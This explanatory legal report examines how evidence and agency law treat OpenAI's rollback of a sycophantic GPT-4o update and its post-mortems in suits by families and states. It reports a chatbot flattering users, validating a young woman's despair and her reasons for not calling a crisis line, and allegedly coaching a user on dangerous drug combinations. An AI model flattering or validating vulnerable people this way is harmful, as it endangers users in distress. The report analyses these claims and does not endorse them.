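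In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man hurt in a vehicle crash blamed an aluminium gearbox and wanted to tell the jury that the manufacturer had switched to malleable iron after the accident. The Supreme Court of California held that section 1151 did not apply to strict liability. It reasoned that the legislature probably would not have used the phrase "culpable conduct", which implies fault, if it had wanted to cover such claims.

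According to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, the court also doubted that a large manufacturer needed encouragement to make repairs, because it believed that concern about public image and future lawsuits would be reason enough. A plaintiff in a strict liability case does not have to prove intention, so the change to the gearbox could help to show that aluminium had been unsafe, whatever the company had thought.

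Since 1997 the federal rule has expressly covered product defects, so the choice of court can decide what a jury hears. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, while the estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams, is suing in state court. Both claim negligence and strict liability, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If their lawyers wanted to use the October 2025 update, the rules would probably work like this:

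| What the lawyers want to prove | Soelberg's estate, federal court | Adams's estate, California court |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was negligent | Inadmissible | Inadmissible |
| ChatGPT had a defective design, under strict liability | Inadmissible | Admissible |
| A safer design was feasible, if OpenAI denies it | Admissible | Admissible |

In the California case, the same jury might have to consider the update for the strict liability claim but ignore it for the negligence claim. A judge can tell jurors to do this, but they may find it difficult.

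California courts have also applied section 1151 to repairs offered as evidence of causation. In *McIntyre v. Colonies Pacific, LLC*, as summarised by Midpage, a property company added security measures after a robbery. The plaintiffs argued that the measures showed what had caused their injuries, not that the company had been careless, but the courts still excluded the evidence. A family claiming negligence would therefore struggle to use OpenAI's later safeguards to show that introducing them earlier would have prevented a death.

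### Is a post-mortem a repair or an admission?

OpenAI also published two explanations of what had gone wrong, and a court might treat these differently from the rollback. Rule 407 does not define "measures", but several federal appeals courts have held that an investigation or report is not a remedial measure, since finding out what caused an accident does not by itself prevent another. American courts also generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it.

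A judge would probably have to separate the repairs in OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May 2025 from its account of earlier events. The promises to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch describe repairs. The statements that OpenAI had no sycophancy test before the launch, and that some expert testers had doubts, describe earlier events, so they look more like admissions. The separation would be imperfect, because jurors who hear that OpenAI had no test can easily guess that it later added one.

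OpenAI's statement that the launch was "the wrong call" is probably an admission too, but a limited one. Careful people also make decisions that turn out badly, so the company could say this without accepting that it was negligent. It also did not admit that it had wanted the flattery.

Under Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a repair is inadmissible to prove a defect, but a manufacturer's written notice of the defect to a purchaser is admissible. A blog post may not count as such a notice, particularly since most ChatGPT users pay nothing and so may not be purchasers.

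There is a good argument for protecting post-mortems as well as repairs. If plaintiffs can use every frank sentence, lawyers will advise operators to publish vaguer accounts or none, and the public will learn less about how these failures happen. But the doubts of OpenAI's testers are important evidence, and it would be odd to keep them from a jury because the company had also described them on its website. Families could still ask for the original records, but they might not know which ones to ask for.

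### Accepting an act after learning of it

Under agency law, which determines when one person's acts count as another's, a later response has a more direct effect. Suppose an employee orders a van in a company's name without authority. If the owner finds out and promptly cancels the order, the company generally owes nothing. But if the owner starts using the van after learning the terms, the company has ratified the purchase, and the law treats it as authorized from the start.

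A company can ratify an act only if it knows the important facts. It can do so implicitly, by keeping the act's benefits or by staying silent when it would be expected to object. Rejecting an act quickly therefore helps a company show that it did not ratify it. When xAI removed the instructions it blamed on unauthorised changes in February and May 2025, it was declining to ratify them.

OpenAI itself approved the release of HH, so it had no unauthorised act to ratify. Ratification, like reactive corporate fault, assigns responsibility but doesn't show what anyone wanted beforehand.

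It could still matter in the California cases, because some plaintiffs are asking for punitive damages. These require proof of something like malice, which in California includes conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company pays punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if someone senior took part in it, authorised it, ratified it, or knowingly employed a dangerous person. If OpenAI's leaders learned that GPT-4o was harming people in distress and knowingly left it as it was, a plaintiff could argue that they accepted the danger from then on, even if the release had been an honest mistake.

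### Purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats intention differently. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider (roughly what this report calls the operator) intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documents. This is almost the opposite of Stafford Beer's view that the purpose of a system is what it does.

The definition is defensible because regulators need to know before a system goes on sale whether it is for something risky, such as choosing job applicants, and they cannot yet judge it by its results. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a company cannot escape every duty by describing a harmless purpose. The Act's ban on certain manipulative techniques covers harmful effects as well as aims.

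By this definition, the rollback did not change what ChatGPT was for, because OpenAI offered it as a general assistant both before and after. Flattery is a way of answering, not a use, so ChatGPT's stated purpose cannot show whether OpenAI wanted it to flatter people.

### How the lawsuits use the withdrawal

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" and alleges that OpenAI meant it to draw people into longer conversations, provide more training data and sell subscriptions. It accuses Altman personally of having approved and "ratified" the company's conduct. Florida still has to prove these allegations.

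Florida cites a newspaper's analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence of a purpose, since people often ask questions to which the right answer is yes. Florida also quotes OpenAI's statement of 29 April 2025 that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and presents it as an admission. Florida lists five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", including Raine. But OpenAI was describing HH, which it released only after Raine's death.

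Florida does not mention that OpenAI withdrew the update. The omission is understandable, because it is not obvious why a company that had built in flattery to keep people talking would remove it within days. The state could have answered that OpenAI went back to a version its chief executive had just criticised. That would have been better evidence for the state's case than the apology.

Florida may not need to prove any purpose. Under its consumer protection law, a company acts wilfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and the penalty can reach $10,000 for each violation. A company that carelessly overlooked the flattery could therefore have acted wilfully in the legal sense, though not in the ordinary one.

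On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Each filed in its own state court, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI allegedly made from young users who came to harm, and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, but notes that the allegations had not been proven in court.

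Arizona's attorney general accused OpenAI of "embedding a trained tendency toward agreement", in a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). That phrase alone could describe an accident. The attorney general also alleged that OpenAI had engineered ChatGPT for "compulsive use among minors", which is a claim about what OpenAI intended and needs much stronger evidence.

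Intention matters more directly in the private suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which concern deaths. In four, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Evidence that a reward signal accidentally made a model too agreeable would do little to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, but it might well support a negligence claim.

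Kristie Carrier is suing over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer who died by suicide in Montreal on 2 July 2025. Her lawyers claim in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed in San Francisco, that the chatbot "performed exactly as OpenAI intended" and that its sycophancy, memory and humanlike manner were deliberate choices to keep people talking. They say that it validated Alice's despair and agreed with her reasons for not calling a crisis line, but acknowledge that it also gave her a crisis number and told her it would not help her die.

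Carrier's lawyers say that OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April, "claimed" to have reversed this a week later, and then kept updating the model without adequate safeguards. Section 1151 should not exclude the rollback, because Alice died more than two months after it. The rollback could help show that OpenAI knew about the problem well before her death, but it does not show that the version she was using in July had the same fault as HH.

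The dates also weaken one of the lawyers' examples. To show how flattering GPT-4o had become by the end of April, they quote an answer in which it took Alice's side in a family quarrel. But it gave that answer on 21 April, three days before OpenAI began releasing HH. The answer fits the milder flattery that users had complained about since March, which the rollback did not remove. A claim that OpenAI tolerated that flattery would be easier to support than a claim that it designed the chatbot to behave exactly as it did with Alice.

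The lawyers also write that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", citing its admission that it "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Taken at face value, the admission suggests the opposite, because OpenAI was saying it had failed to foresee something. The 2 May post-mortem would support their claim better, since OpenAI wrote there that it had gone ahead despite testers' doubts.

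### OpenAI's answers

One of OpenAI's main defences is that ChatGPT is not a product. Field (2026) reports that OpenAI argued this in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a shooting at Florida State University. It also argued there that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

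If California's courts agreed, the families would lose their strict liability claims and could no longer rely on *Ault*. They could still sue for negligence, but section 1151 would stop them from using later repairs to prove negligence. How the courts classify ChatGPT could therefore also affect how much the jury hears about what OpenAI changed.

An earlier case against another chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, gives the families some support, but accounts of it differ. According to National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left open whether the chatbot was a product, and that the parties later settled. The accounts may differ because the judge was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead. A federal court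 in Florida also cannot bind California's courts on California law.

The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in May 2025, sued OpenAI a year later, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to combine dangerous substances. A company spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). The version's withdrawal may be a good reason for a court not to order changes to it, but does not rebut the claim that it was defective when Nelson used it.

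Pusateri answered the eight states in a similar way. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) quotes him saying that "no system is perfect" and that the company would keep improving measures such as parental controls. Both replies are about what OpenAI has done since. They are reasonable public statements, but they do not show what the company knew and accepted in 2025.

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which Carrier's lawyers cite, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute that the chatbot caused a death, or argue that the company could not have foreseen the danger.

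### Rulings up to December 2026

Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 of the California suits and recommended San Francisco for the later proceedings, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). He also paused the cases until they had a trial judge. Coordination lets one judge handle questions common to all of them, which could include how to treat the rollback and the post-mortem.

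On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the suit by Soelberg's estate while the state case over his mother's death went ahead. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that he found the two cases different enough to continue side by side. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether OpenAI had intended the chatbot's behaviour.

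In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father was among the relatives still pursuing their claims there on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).
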